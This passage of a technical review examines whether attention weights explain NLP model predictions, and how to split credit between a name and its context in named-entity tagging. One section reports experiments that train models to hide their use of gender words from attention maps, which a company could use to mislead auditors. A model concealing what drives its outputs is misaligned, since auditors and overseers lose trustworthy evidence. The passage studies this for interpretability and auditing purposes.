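|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |

The third column raises a problem for the whole experiment, because attention can't be expected to explain much in a model that does almost as well with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news datasets for this reason and called the film-review sentences borderline. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. On patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a good deal from model to model even without an adversary, so some of the distance that Jain and Wallace found is ordinary variation.

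The trained alternatives still support part of the original criticism, because they are complete models that predict equally well with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this, though they found that meeting their stricter condition reduced accuracy more than the results of the text-by-text search had indicated.

Their best evidence in favour of attention comes from a different test. They trained a simple network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and varied the weights it used to combine the words. On IMDB, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with fixed weights from the original LSTM model, and 0.700 with fixed weights from a trained adversary. The original model's weights therefore hold information about which words matter that another model can use. The adversary itself scored 0.905 on the same task,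 although its weights pointed to unhelpful words. Its LSTM had probably moved the information it needed to other positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. This reasonably defends a ranking when evidence is redundant, as in the Romanov sentence, where highlighting either the surname or "abdicated" would be informative. But it doesn't help divide credit between words. If one model gives a word 0.9 of the weight, another gives it 0.1, and both make the same predictions, we can't determine from the weights alone how much of the label to attribute to that word. We would also need to know what each model does.

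### Removing the largest weights first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim about attention, that the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the layers above, whatever words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models classified questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes per task.

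Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item. The exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were close. But the predicted class usually stayed the same, even in models whose final attention layer covered ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that the evidence is often spread across a document. For example, any of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sports. If so, the weights may have ranked the sentences correctly even though removing the top one usually didn't change the prediction.

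One test compared ranking items by attention weight with ranking them by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. It removed items from the top of each ranking downwards until the predicted class changed, since a good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (a network that mixes neighbouring words before attention), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The attention weights were still of some use, since ranking by them beat a random order, and multiplying the gradient by the weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

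The encoder made a large difference here too. With a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large fraction of the words before the class changed, whichever ranking they followed. They needed far fewer removals with an encoder that covers only two neighbours on each side, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith, and independently Jain and Wallace, found that attention ranks words best when each vector still represents its own word.

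### Models trained to hide what they use

The adversaries that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained had only to attend differently from the original. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to avoid attending to particular words while still using them. If $I$ is the set of words to hide, they added this penalty to the training loss:

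$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big).$$

The penalty is zero if those words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where most surgeons were men. An LSTM model classified 96.4% of them correctly and gave 50.3% of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr.". Without those words, accuracy fell to 93.3%. After training with the penalty, the gender words got less than 0.01% of the attention but accuracy was 96.7%, so the model was almost certainly still using them.

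Pruthi and colleagues showed the highlighted biographies to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlighting used the original weights, and none when it used the manipulated weights. They still rated the manipulated highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the original. The sample is very small, but the result needs little statistical support because nobody can detect a word's influence from highlighting that leaves the word unmarked.

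The models used at least two tricks. In a related task where the pronouns alone determine the answer, Pruthi and colleagues set all of a manipulated LSTM model's attention to pronouns to zero. The model still got more than 99% right because the LSTM had already copied the information into neighbouring hidden states. A model without an LSTM couldn't copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny weights. The measure by Kobayashi and colleagues, which multiplies each weight by the length of its vector, should expose the second trick, but exposing the first would require tracing the information back to the input words.

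Hiding attention lowered performance more in translation, which relies more on attention. Pruthi and colleagues reduced the attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1%, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6. A smaller reduction, to 7.0%, lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

These experiments matter most for audits. A company that wanted to conceal its model's use of gender could present an attention map with little weight on gendered words, and an auditor who didn't know how the company had trained the model couldn't rely on the map. The experiments don't show that ordinary models hide anything, since a model would learn to do so only if something in training rewarded it.

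### Why not use a method designed for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that the dispute had overlooked a simple alternative, input saliency methods such as gradients and leave-one-out. People who examine attention weights are mostly developers who want to know which input words mattered for a prediction. Saliency methods address that question directly and usually follow the whole path from the input words to the output. Attention weights describe one point along that path, where each vector may already mix information from several words. Researchers often judge attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who trusts gradients enough to do that wouldn't use them instead.

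They also distinguish a word's saliency from the sensitivity that a gradient measures. The dot product of the gradient for class $c$ with the word's own vector,

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c \cdot x_i,$$

estimates how much the current word adds to the score. A model can be very sensitive at a position where the current word adds almost nothing. An attention weight measures neither, and it doesn't refer to any particular class.

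Attention still has advantages. The weights are part of the model's computation, whereas LIME's scores come from a second model that only approximates the first. The weights also come with every prediction without extra computation, though this advantage is small because a gradient needs only one additional backward pass and about one line of code. Bibal and colleagues add that a model has to learn its attention weights anyway, so it would be convenient if they could also serve as explanations.

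The best argument for attention is that it can help describe what a head does across many sentences. A gradient can indicate that "abdicated" mattered to the label of "Romanov", but not that a particular head links subjects to their verbs. Bastings and Filippova accept this use and object only to treating the weights as scores for the input words. They also concede that saliency methods have faults and that some are unreliable.

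### Does the answer depend on the task?

Bibal and colleagues conclude that whether attention works as an explanation depends on the task. It works well in studies of grammar. Clark and colleagues studied BERT, Vig and Belinkov studied GPT-2, and both groups found heads that follow particular grammatical relations or parts of speech. Bibal and colleagues call these findings global explanations because they describe a model's general behaviour without accounting for any single prediction.

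Defenders of attention as an explanation for single predictions rely on a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues. When the input was one text, as in classifying reviews, attention acted much like a gate, and changing the weights did little harm. When the model had to relate two texts, as in translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another, changing the weights did serious harm, and attention agreed better with other measures of importance. This would help explain why the early results looked so bad for attention, since most came from classifying single texts.

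The pattern isn't consistent, though. Question answering also relates two texts, a passage and a question, but it produced some of the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study. The correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.20 on CNN articles and between 0.17 and 0.30 on three sets of artificial stories.

Vashishth and colleagues exclude transformers from their comparison of attention with gates because transformer attention connects the words of a text to one another. Their worse result for single-text tasks therefore does not necessarily apply to named entity recognition with a transformer. The grammatical findings are more relevant to tagging. They could show that a BERT head usually links subjects to verbs, but it would take a separate test to show whether that link affected the label of "Romanov" in one sentence.

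### From recurrent networks to transformers

Most of the early experiments used one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, with no heads to combine. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention might behave differently, and Bibal and colleagues found few later studies of multi-head attention as explanation.

Transformers also mix information from different words in each hidden state, and this problem gets worse with depth. But the finding that attention hardly matters in LSTM classifiers probably doesn't apply to transformers. In an LSTM classifier, the recurrent network has already spread information through the text before attention acts, so equal weights can do almost as well as learned ones. A transformer relies on attention alone to spread that information. However, the early LSTM models had no residual connection around the attention layer, so everything that reached the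 classifier passed through the attention weights, which isn't true of a transformer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested a transformer on a task where the right computation is known. The inputs are strings of balanced brackets such as "[()]". To predict the next closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket. One simple solution is to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had seen attention heads do roughly this.

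Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a pattern. Suppose that the first layer records only each bracket's type and how deeply it is nested. To predict perfectly on strings of any length, the second layer must make the contributions of each matched pair cancel:

$$a_{\text{open}}\,v_{\text{open}} + a_{\text{close}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0,$$

apart from a constant shift that layer normalization removes. If a pair left anything behind, repeating it often enough would swamp the rest of the sum, and the model would lose track of which bracket was still open. With suitable value vectors and a large enough feed-forward network, the condition is also sufficient.

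A transformer can predict the right closing bracket while attending equally to every bracket before it. After "[()", the vectors for "(" and ")" cancel, leaving the vector for "[", so the model predicts "]". The attention heat map is flat even though only "[" determines the prediction. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with equal attention weights were more than 99% accurate.

They also trained two-layer models with one head and no such restriction, starting from 40 sets of random weights. All the models they tested reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed almost as much as random ones. The average squared difference between two models' patterns on a 16-bracket string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed a simple first layer in advance, the difference fell to 0.24, so training sometimes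 settles on similar patterns.

Variation between models doesn't prove that any one attention pattern misdescribes its model, since two models may solve the task differently. The flat map is stronger evidence, but its ranking is reasonable by at least one standard. Deleting the ")" from "[()" changes the correct answer from "]" to ")", so leave-one-out would also mark that bracket as important. The map doesn't show that two of the brackets cancel, which depends on the value vectors. The result comes from artificial strings and single-head models, but it shows that a transformer's attention pattern need not resemble the structure of the task it solves.

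### Changing attention in language models

Attention weights could also affect a model's output without being easy to interpret. Grimsley and colleagues (2020), cited by Bibal and colleagues, argue that attention weights can't be causal explanations because nobody can change them while holding the rest of the network fixed. But an experimenter can hold fixed everything the network computed before the change and treat any later differences as its effect, as several recent studies of language models do.

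In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) strengthened attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers believe help a model keep track of context. They added a bonus $\delta$ to the score of every such token before softmax, in all heads and layers. At $\delta = 2$, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This produced no significant improvement in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances offset small losses at longer ones. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, though that result rests on only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, and that the amount of attention they receive matters little.

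The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight relative to an ordinary token by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so a rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small. They confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions back. They also report the outcome in percentage points of "degradation", which their formula defines as the decline of attention with distance, so it isn't clear how directly the test measured the models' predictions. Giving the same bonus to every common function word in every head could also help some heads and harm others.

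Maka and colleagues found that a more targeted change, redirecting single heads during translation, can affect behaviour. But in Busigin and Pinter's copying experiment, the weights made almost no difference, while the value vectors made a large difference. Whether redistributing attention changes a prediction therefore depends on the head and on what its value vectors contain.

Other researchers intervene on whole heads. According to Kadem and Zheng, Basile and colleagues (2025) identified 32 heads associated with toxic language, and suppressing them reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did. Suppressing heads associated with countries made a model worse at geography questions but not at others. This is good evidence that heads have specific functions. But Basile and colleagues chose the heads by matching their outputs to words in the vocabulary, so the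 result doesn't show that the heads could be found from their attention weights.

### Routing, ranking and credit

The evidence supports the claim about routing, as long as it is about positions, not words. The weights are the numbers a head uses to mix its inputs, and Pascual and colleagues found that in BERT they closely match the measured contributions of those inputs. But the routing may reveal little about the model's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word got an average of 0.011 of the attention when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't, while "Do not" got 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads, which could hide a difference in one important head.

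The evidence partly supports the claim that attention ranks words by their contribution. Attention usually ranks words better than chance. It does best when the model has mixed little information between words, and gradients or removal tests often do better in deeper or recurrent models. Learned head weights can improve the ranking, but learning them requires removal tests.

The claim about credit has the least support. An experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, though designed for another purpose, is one of the few that can test it in a multi-head transformer. They fine-tuned BERT-base on several tasks while preventing the words of interest from exchanging information with the rest of the text. Only the CLS token could attend to both groups. The table shows the attention from CLS to those words before any attempt to hide them, and the accuracy with and without the words.

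| Task | Words of interest | Mean over heads | Maximum over heads | Accuracy with them | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 13.9% | 99.7% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Male or female subject | Gender words | 80.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 72.8% |
| Film-review sentiment | The review itself | 59.0% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 50.4% |
| Admission from reference letters | Rank and percentile | 2.6% | 28.9% | 74.7% | 68.2% |

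With the same model and weights, the surgeon result is 13.9% using the mean and 99.7% using the maximum. Neither rule tracks how much the words improve accuracy across tasks. Gender words get far more attention than rank and percentile under both rules, but they add only 2.2 points of accuracy for surgeons, while rank and percentile add 6.5 points to the predictions from reference letters.

The film-review task comes closest to having a known answer. Each input joins a review to a random opening sentence from Wikipedia, which has no bearing on whether the review is positive, so all the credit should go to the review. The mean gives the review 59.0%, not much more than the 45.5% it would get if every token received equal attention. The maximum gives it 96.2%, but Pruthi and colleagues don't report the maximum for the Wikipedia sentence, which could also be high if a single head attends to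 it.

They then trained BERT with a penalty on attention to the review. The review's mean share of attention fell below 0.01%, and accuracy stayed at 90.9%. They don't specify which layers the penalty covered, so the CLS token may have collected the review's information in a layer without it. Either way, the review still determined the prediction, even though the measured attention weights on it were close to zero.

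## Measuring the split by removal or by design

In the film-review task, Pruthi and colleagues showed without attention weights that the review determined the label. They removed the review, and accuracy fell to about chance. This kind of test changes the input and observes the output, so it needs no rule for combining heads, tokens or layers. One can test a word and its context in the same way, by masking either of them or swapping the name for another. One can also build the split into the model by processing the word and the context on separate paths. These methods avoid the problems of attention weights, but they still don't give a single pair of numbers.

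### Masking the word or the context

In "Romanov spoke on Tuesday", the verb is a weaker clue that Romanov is a person than "abdicated" would be, because governments and companies also "speak" in the news. In an invented example, a tagger might give "person" a probability of $v(wc) = 0.95$ on the full sentence, $v(w) = 0.80$ with the context masked, $v(c) = 0.60$ with the name masked and $v(\varnothing) = 0.20$ with everything masked.

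Masking the name shows what the model can do with the context alone and what it loses without the name. Masking the context does the same with the roles reversed. Neither test measures how much of the final vector came from each source.

Sun lists deleting, masking and replacing as three ways to perturb a token. Deleting the target word doesn't work for tagging, because it also removes the position that needs a label. A placeholder keeps the position, but it can add or destroy information. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), on detecting evasive answers from politicians, describes replacing every person's name with the same placeholder, "PERSON" in brackets. In a tagging test, that placeholder would reveal the label. It also makes all the names identical, so a sentence in which John blames Mary Johnson becomes one in which PERSON blames PERSON. Numbering the placeholders distinguishes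 the people.

### Several splits from the same four scores

The removal measure is the loss from taking one source away:

$$R_w = v(wc) - v(c) = 0.95 - 0.60 = 0.35, \qquad R_c = v(wc) - v(w) = 0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15.$$

The alone measure is the gain from adding one source to an empty input:

$$A_w = v(w) - v(\varnothing) = 0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60, \qquad A_c = v(c) - v(\varnothing) = 0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40.$$

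Together, the two sources raise the score by $0.95 - 0.20 = 0.75$, but the removal values add up to 0.50 and the alone values to 1.00.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, always accounts for exactly the total. It adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each source's gains. If the word comes first, it gains 0.60 and the context then adds 0.15. If the context comes first, it gains 0.40 and the word then adds 0.35. The averages are

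$$S_w = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_w + R_w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 + 0.35) = 0.475, \qquad S_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_c + R_c) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.15) = 0.275.$$

They sum to 0.75 because the gains in each order do.

The three measures differ because the sources interact. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, define the interaction between two phrases as the importance of the combination minus the importance of each part on its own. Here that gives

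$$I = \big[v(wc) - v(\varnothing)\big] - A_w - A_c = v(wc) - v(w) - v(c) + v(\varnothing) = -0.25.$$

A negative interaction means that the sources overlap, so both together are worth less than the sum of their values alone. The interaction is also the difference between each source's removal and alone measures, since $R_w = A_w + I$ and $R_c = A_c + I$. The Shapley value adds half of the interaction to each source's alone value. Splitting the overlap equally between the word and the context is a fair convention, but nothing in the model requires it.

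The convention also hides how the sources interact. Suppose either source alone is enough to raise the score from 0.20 to 0.95. Each then has a Shapley value of 0.375. If each is useless alone and only the combination raises the score to 0.95, each again gets 0.375. The interaction is −0.75 in the first case and +0.75 in the second, so telling the cases apart requires this third number.

Grouping also affects the split, as it did when combining attention weights over tokens. A sentence might contain a name and two context words, any one of which is enough for the model to make its prediction. For the same sentence and model, the name gets half the credit if the whole context counts as one player, but a third if each context word is a player.

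It is also hard to say what the score should be when everything is masked. Most words in the CoNLL data aren't names, so a tagger with no evidence might reasonably give "person" 0.05 instead of 0.20. The removal values wouldn't change, but the Shapley values would rise to 0.55 and 0.35, and the interaction would become −0.40.

### Overlap on one scale may disappear on another

Much of the overlap in this example comes from measuring in probabilities, which can't go above 1. Odds, the probability of a label divided by the probability that it is wrong, have no such ceiling. With everything masked, the odds of "person" are $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$. The name raises them to 4, a factor of 16, and the context raises them to 1.5, a factor of 6. If the two were independent pieces of evidence, the odds with both would be

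$$0.25 \times 16 \times 6 = 24,$$

or a probability of 0.96. The tagger's 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19, so it treats the name and the context almost as independent evidence.

Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so the formulas above apply unchanged. The three measures nearly agree on the log-odds scale, where the word gets 62% of the combined credit by removal, 61% when measured alone and 61% by the Shapley value. With the same model and masked inputs, the corresponding shares on the probability scale are 70%, 60% and 63%.

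Changing the scale doesn't always remove an interaction. In the earlier Romanov example, the probability was 0.95 with the word alone, 0.94 with the context alone and 0.20 with neither. Independent evidence would give odds of about 1,190 with both sources, but the actual probability of 0.98 corresponds to odds of only 49, so the sources are redundant on either scale. Anyone who reports an interaction should state the scale, because changing it can remove a small interaction.

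### When the model has never seen a masked input

The main objection to the four scores is that three of them come from inputs unlike anything in the training data. A model may do badly on a masked sentence because the masks themselves disrupt it, even if the missing words were unnecessary. For instance, the placeholder that Agarwal and colleagues put in place of each name never appeared in fine-tuning.

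Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, show how large the effect can be. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way and then masked every token, leaving only the length of the text. The models did worse than if they had always guessed the most common class. A score like $v(\varnothing)$ may therefore reflect the masks more than the missing evidence, and the alone, Shapley and interaction values all depend on it.

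One remedy is to train a new model on the reduced input, as Agarwal and colleagues did for word-only BERT. This shows how useful a source can be to a model trained on it, but not how the original model uses that source.

Another remedy is to fill the gap with plausible words. Jin and colleagues keep the word of interest, replace the words around it with samples from a language model, and measure the effect of hiding the word in each sampled sentence. With $K$ sampled contexts $c_k$, the importance of word $w$ is

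$$\phi(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(w, c_k) - s(\text{padding}, c_k)\big],$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the label and padding tokens stand in for the hidden word. They used 20 samples and replaced ten neighbouring words. If the samples replace the entire context, they call the result context-independent importance.

For "Romanov", this would measure how strongly the surname pushes the model towards "person", by averaging the effect of removing it over the sentences in which it is likely to occur. "Abdicated" would no longer affect the result. The average describes what the model has learned about the word, and may differ from the word's contribution to any one sentence.

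The difference matters when words change each other's effect. Jin and colleagues give the example of "not interesting" in a negative review. Removing "interesting" makes the review less negative, so the word counts as negative in a removal test on that sentence, though it would count as positive if its effect were averaged over other contexts.

To test the method, they trained a simple model that gives each word one fixed coefficient regardless of context, then correlated these coefficients with each method's scores. The tasks included film reviews and relation extraction (deciding how two named things in a sentence are connected).

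| Method | BERT, film reviews | BERT, relations | LSTM, film reviews | LSTM, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the word | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Show the word alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Hide the word in sampled contexts | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Sampling did best throughout, but the standard is biased towards it because a fixed coefficient is a kind of context-independent importance. Showing the word alone worked about as well as hiding it for the LSTM, but badly for BERT, so $v(w)$ may be unreliable for a transformer that has only processed whole sentences.

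Sampling only partly answers the objection, because the hidden word still becomes padding, which leaves half of the inputs unusual. One could sample a replacement for the name as well, but a good language model would fill the gap before "abdicated" with other people's names. The tagger would still output "person", and the name would appear to contribute nothing. This would correctly show that the name adds little to what the context already implies, but not what the tagger does when the name is missing.

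### Training the model to expect masks

Madsen and colleagues (2023) changed the model instead. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each example in the other half. Across 16 classification datasets, this did not lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks. With every token masked, the new models did about as well as guessing the most common class. In a statistical test, partly masked inputs consistently resembled the training data only for the models trained this way, though such a test can never prove that an input is familiar.

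The datasets didn't cover name tagging, but the method should work for it too. A tagger could be trained on the inputs needed here, with the name masked, the context masked, or both.

This practice may alter the split, however. Training on masked names improved BERT's score on the misleading names that Ghaddar and colleagues collected, presumably because BERT had learned to use the context more. The four scores would then be valid only for the new tagger, not the one it replaced. That is not a problem if people use the new tagger, as Madsen and colleagues recommend.

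Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this requirement part of the definition of faithfulness. Under their definition, an explanation is faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as masking tokens, and has to meet two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The explanation's scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
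- **Validity.** The model's training covered the altered inputs.

They built an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy both. It learns by filling in masked tokens at every level of masking, so a mask is a normal input that carries no information about the token at that position. A token's score is how much the output's logit (its value before softmax) falls when a mask replaces that token.

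The definition is useful because it makes people name the interventions, but it doesn't determine how to divide the effect between word and context. If the only interventions are masking the word and masking the context, the removal values of 0.35 and 0.15 match the measured effects exactly, because they are those effects. If the set also includes masking both, adding the two values predicts a fall of 0.50, but the actual fall is 0.75. The error of 0.25 is the size of the interaction. Training on masks makes this measurement trustworthy but doesn't eliminate the interaction.

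### Swapping one name for another

Swapping the name avoids placeholders altogether. If $w'$ is the new name, the effect is

$$v(w, c) - v(w', c).$$

When a name is replaced with another instead of removed, the sentence still contains a capitalized name. The test therefore isolates how much the model relies on which name it is. If the new name is of the same type, the correct label stays the same, and a model that used only context would do as well as before.

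He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, did this for sentences such as "Steve Jobs founded Apple in a garage." They replaced the names in three test sets with others of the same type from Wikidata, a public database, and tested two existing systems, LUKE and IRE. The table gives F1 scores.

| System | Names | TACRED | TACREV | Re-TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | Original | 70.8 | 80.2 | 88.9 |
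| LUKE | Swapped | 44.4 | 50.6 | 39.4 |
| IRE | Original | 71.3 | 79.4 | 87.4 |
| IRE | Swapped | 50.9 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

On Re-TACRED, LUKE lost more than half of its score even though the words stating the relation had not changed. According to earlier work that He and colleagues cite, the names alone are enough to predict the relation in over half of TACRED's examples.

These drops are probably larger than random swaps would cause. He and colleagues trained a network to predict relations from the names alone, then used it to choose replacements that revealed as little as possible about the correct relation. Some of the new names may have suggested a wrong relation. The drops therefore show how far performance can fall when names stop helping, and their size depends partly on how the replacements were chosen.

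A swap can also make the sentence unnatural. To avoid this, He and colleagues generated several versions and kept the one that GPT-2, a language model, scored as most natural. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a tagger whose developers tried swapping organization names during training, matching replacements by language and type. They kept the original names in the final version because the swaps did not help. This result could mean that the tagger relies partly on memorized names, or that it suffers when a name doesn't suit its sentence, such as a bank's name in a report about football.

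### Names and context in large language models

Zhan and colleagues tested large language models for memorization by swapping the labels and leaving the names unchanged. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) changed the names instead in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* They collected about 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into five short texts where it could refer to either a person or the other kind of thing. One begins "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." Adomite is a surname one letter away from the mineral adamite. The next sentence, about a culprit who stayed for a few days, allows both readings.

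The table gives the share of names each system recognized as human, along with its result for 200 common American first names. Flair is an older, specialized tagger.

| System | Ambiguous names | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Flair | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Because the texts were deliberately ambiguous, a model had to rely much more on the name. GPT-5 recognized 87% of the names that resemble places but only 12% of those that resemble minerals. The ambiguous names are also much rarer than the common ones, so the gap reflects both their resemblance to other words and their unfamiliarity. For names resembling organizations and bacteria, recognition generally rose with the number of search results, which suggests that familiarity matters at least for those names.

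The context still had some effect. In each ambiguous group, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different answers for at least 10% of the names when the text changed, even though the texts in a group share a structure and theme. The same model's recognition rate rose from 0.78 to 0.95 after Pham and colleagues added a hint about unusual names and one worked example to the prompt. A measured split can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the model and the sentence.

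People also found the texts hard. In a survey, 204 volunteers classified 66% of the ambiguous names as human, but the survey focused on names that language models often got wrong. Newer models have closed most of the gap. In a later addition to the paper, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash recognized 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names. They may use the context better or know more rare surnames, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

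Familiar names and numbers seem to help even when the answer doesn't depend on them. In *MemoReason* (2026), language models answered questions from a document before and after its names and numbers were changed, and scores dropped even on questions whose answers stayed the same. Other researchers use swaps to train models. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) presents a dataset in which swapped names make a text contradict what a model remembers, so that the model learns to follow the text.

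*IRC-Bench* (2026) instead removes the name completely. Systems have to identify a particular person, place or event from a first-person reminiscence, which is much harder than choosing a type. The two best systems succeeded in about 41% and 43% of cases. GPT-4o judged that 42% of a sample of 500 texts contained enough clues, and *IRC-Bench* infers that the best systems are close to the limit. The similar percentages are suggestive, but the systems may not have solved the same texts that GPT-4o considered solvable. GPT-4o had also seen the version with the name, and clues tend to look more obvious to someone who knows the answer.

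### Models with separate paths

A model with separate paths would make masking unnecessary. In the simplest design, one network reads only the word, another reads only the context, and the model adds their scores for each tag $t$:

$$s_t(w, c) = b_t + f_t(w) + g_t(c).$$

If a missing source contributes zero, removing the word lowers the score by $f_t(w)$, and adding it to an empty input raises the score by $f_t(w)$. The removal, alone and Shapley values are then identical, and the interaction is zero. For a choice between "person" and "not a person", this holds for the log-odds, but the probabilities can still show some overlap.

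The drawback is that the model can't represent real interactions. It would handle "Romanov spoke on Tuesday" well, giving 0.96 instead of 0.95. In the more redundant example with "abdicated", it would count the same evidence twice, unless training made it understate each clue. It also couldn't check whether two words match. In Sun's fact-checking example, "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. A tagger has the same problem when "Jordan" appears in one clause and "Mr. Jordan" in another. The word path detects a name and the context path detects an honorific before a name, but neither can establish that the two names are the same.

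In *Modeling word interpretation with deep language models*, Aina, Brochhagen and Boleda separated the sources in a related task, representing what a word means in its sentence. One source was the word's fixed vector, and the other was the language model's prediction of which words would fit there. They compared the results with substitutes that people suggested for the word. Combining the sources worked better than using either alone. The balance between them seemed to change with context, so one fixed ratio would not describe every sentence, even when the sources can be read separately.

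Another option is to train two complete systems, but comparing them can be misleading. Tack (2024), in *ITEC at MLSP 2024*, predicted how difficult French words are for learners, using one model that reads the word alone and another that reads it in its sentence. The predictions had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.50 for the word-only model and 0.35 for the model with context. Subtracting the first correlation from the second would give the context a negative contribution. But the models have different architectures, so the difference could come from how the context model processes a sentence. Tack's own explanation is that the ratings mostly reflect whether learners know a word at all.

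He and colleagues tested a product of experts, a design in which a separate path predicts the relation from the two names alone. The method multiplies that path's probabilities by those of a full model and rescales the result, which reduces the influence of training examples that can be solved from the names alone. With LUKE on TACRED, the F1 score rose from 44.4 to 47.6 on swapped names but fell from 70.8 to 63.3 on the original test.

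Their own method, MixDebias, lost much less accuracy. It trains the model to give similar predictions before and after a name swap. It also estimates how much each example depends on its names by subtracting a multiple of the context-only probability from the full one. When the multiple is 1, this estimate is the removal measure $R_w$. With MixDebias, LUKE scored 62.4 on swapped names and 69.9 on the original test. The improvement came from changing what the model learned, but the trained model still mixes names and context in one network. The product of experts doesn't cleanly separate the two either, because its full model also takes the names as input.

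Steerling-8B has a different kind of readable path. Before its output layer, it represents the text as a set of concepts, such as sports or politics, and the logit of each possible output $y$ is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_k \phi_k(y) + \rho(y).$$

Here $\phi_k(y)$ is the contribution of concept $k$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Making the model readable therefore appears to lower its score only modestly, though the difference in computation makes the effect hard to measure exactly.

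Even when contributions add up exactly to a score, each one can depend on interactions earlier in the computation. Steerling-8B computes each concept with a transformer that has already mixed the words, just as each gate in the gated LSTM depended on both sources. A concept may also encode more information than its name suggests, a problem known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Knowing that "sports" raised the score for ORG doesn't show whether the concept came from "Philadelphia" or from the match report around it. To find out, one would have to mask the name and measure how much of the concept's contribution remained.
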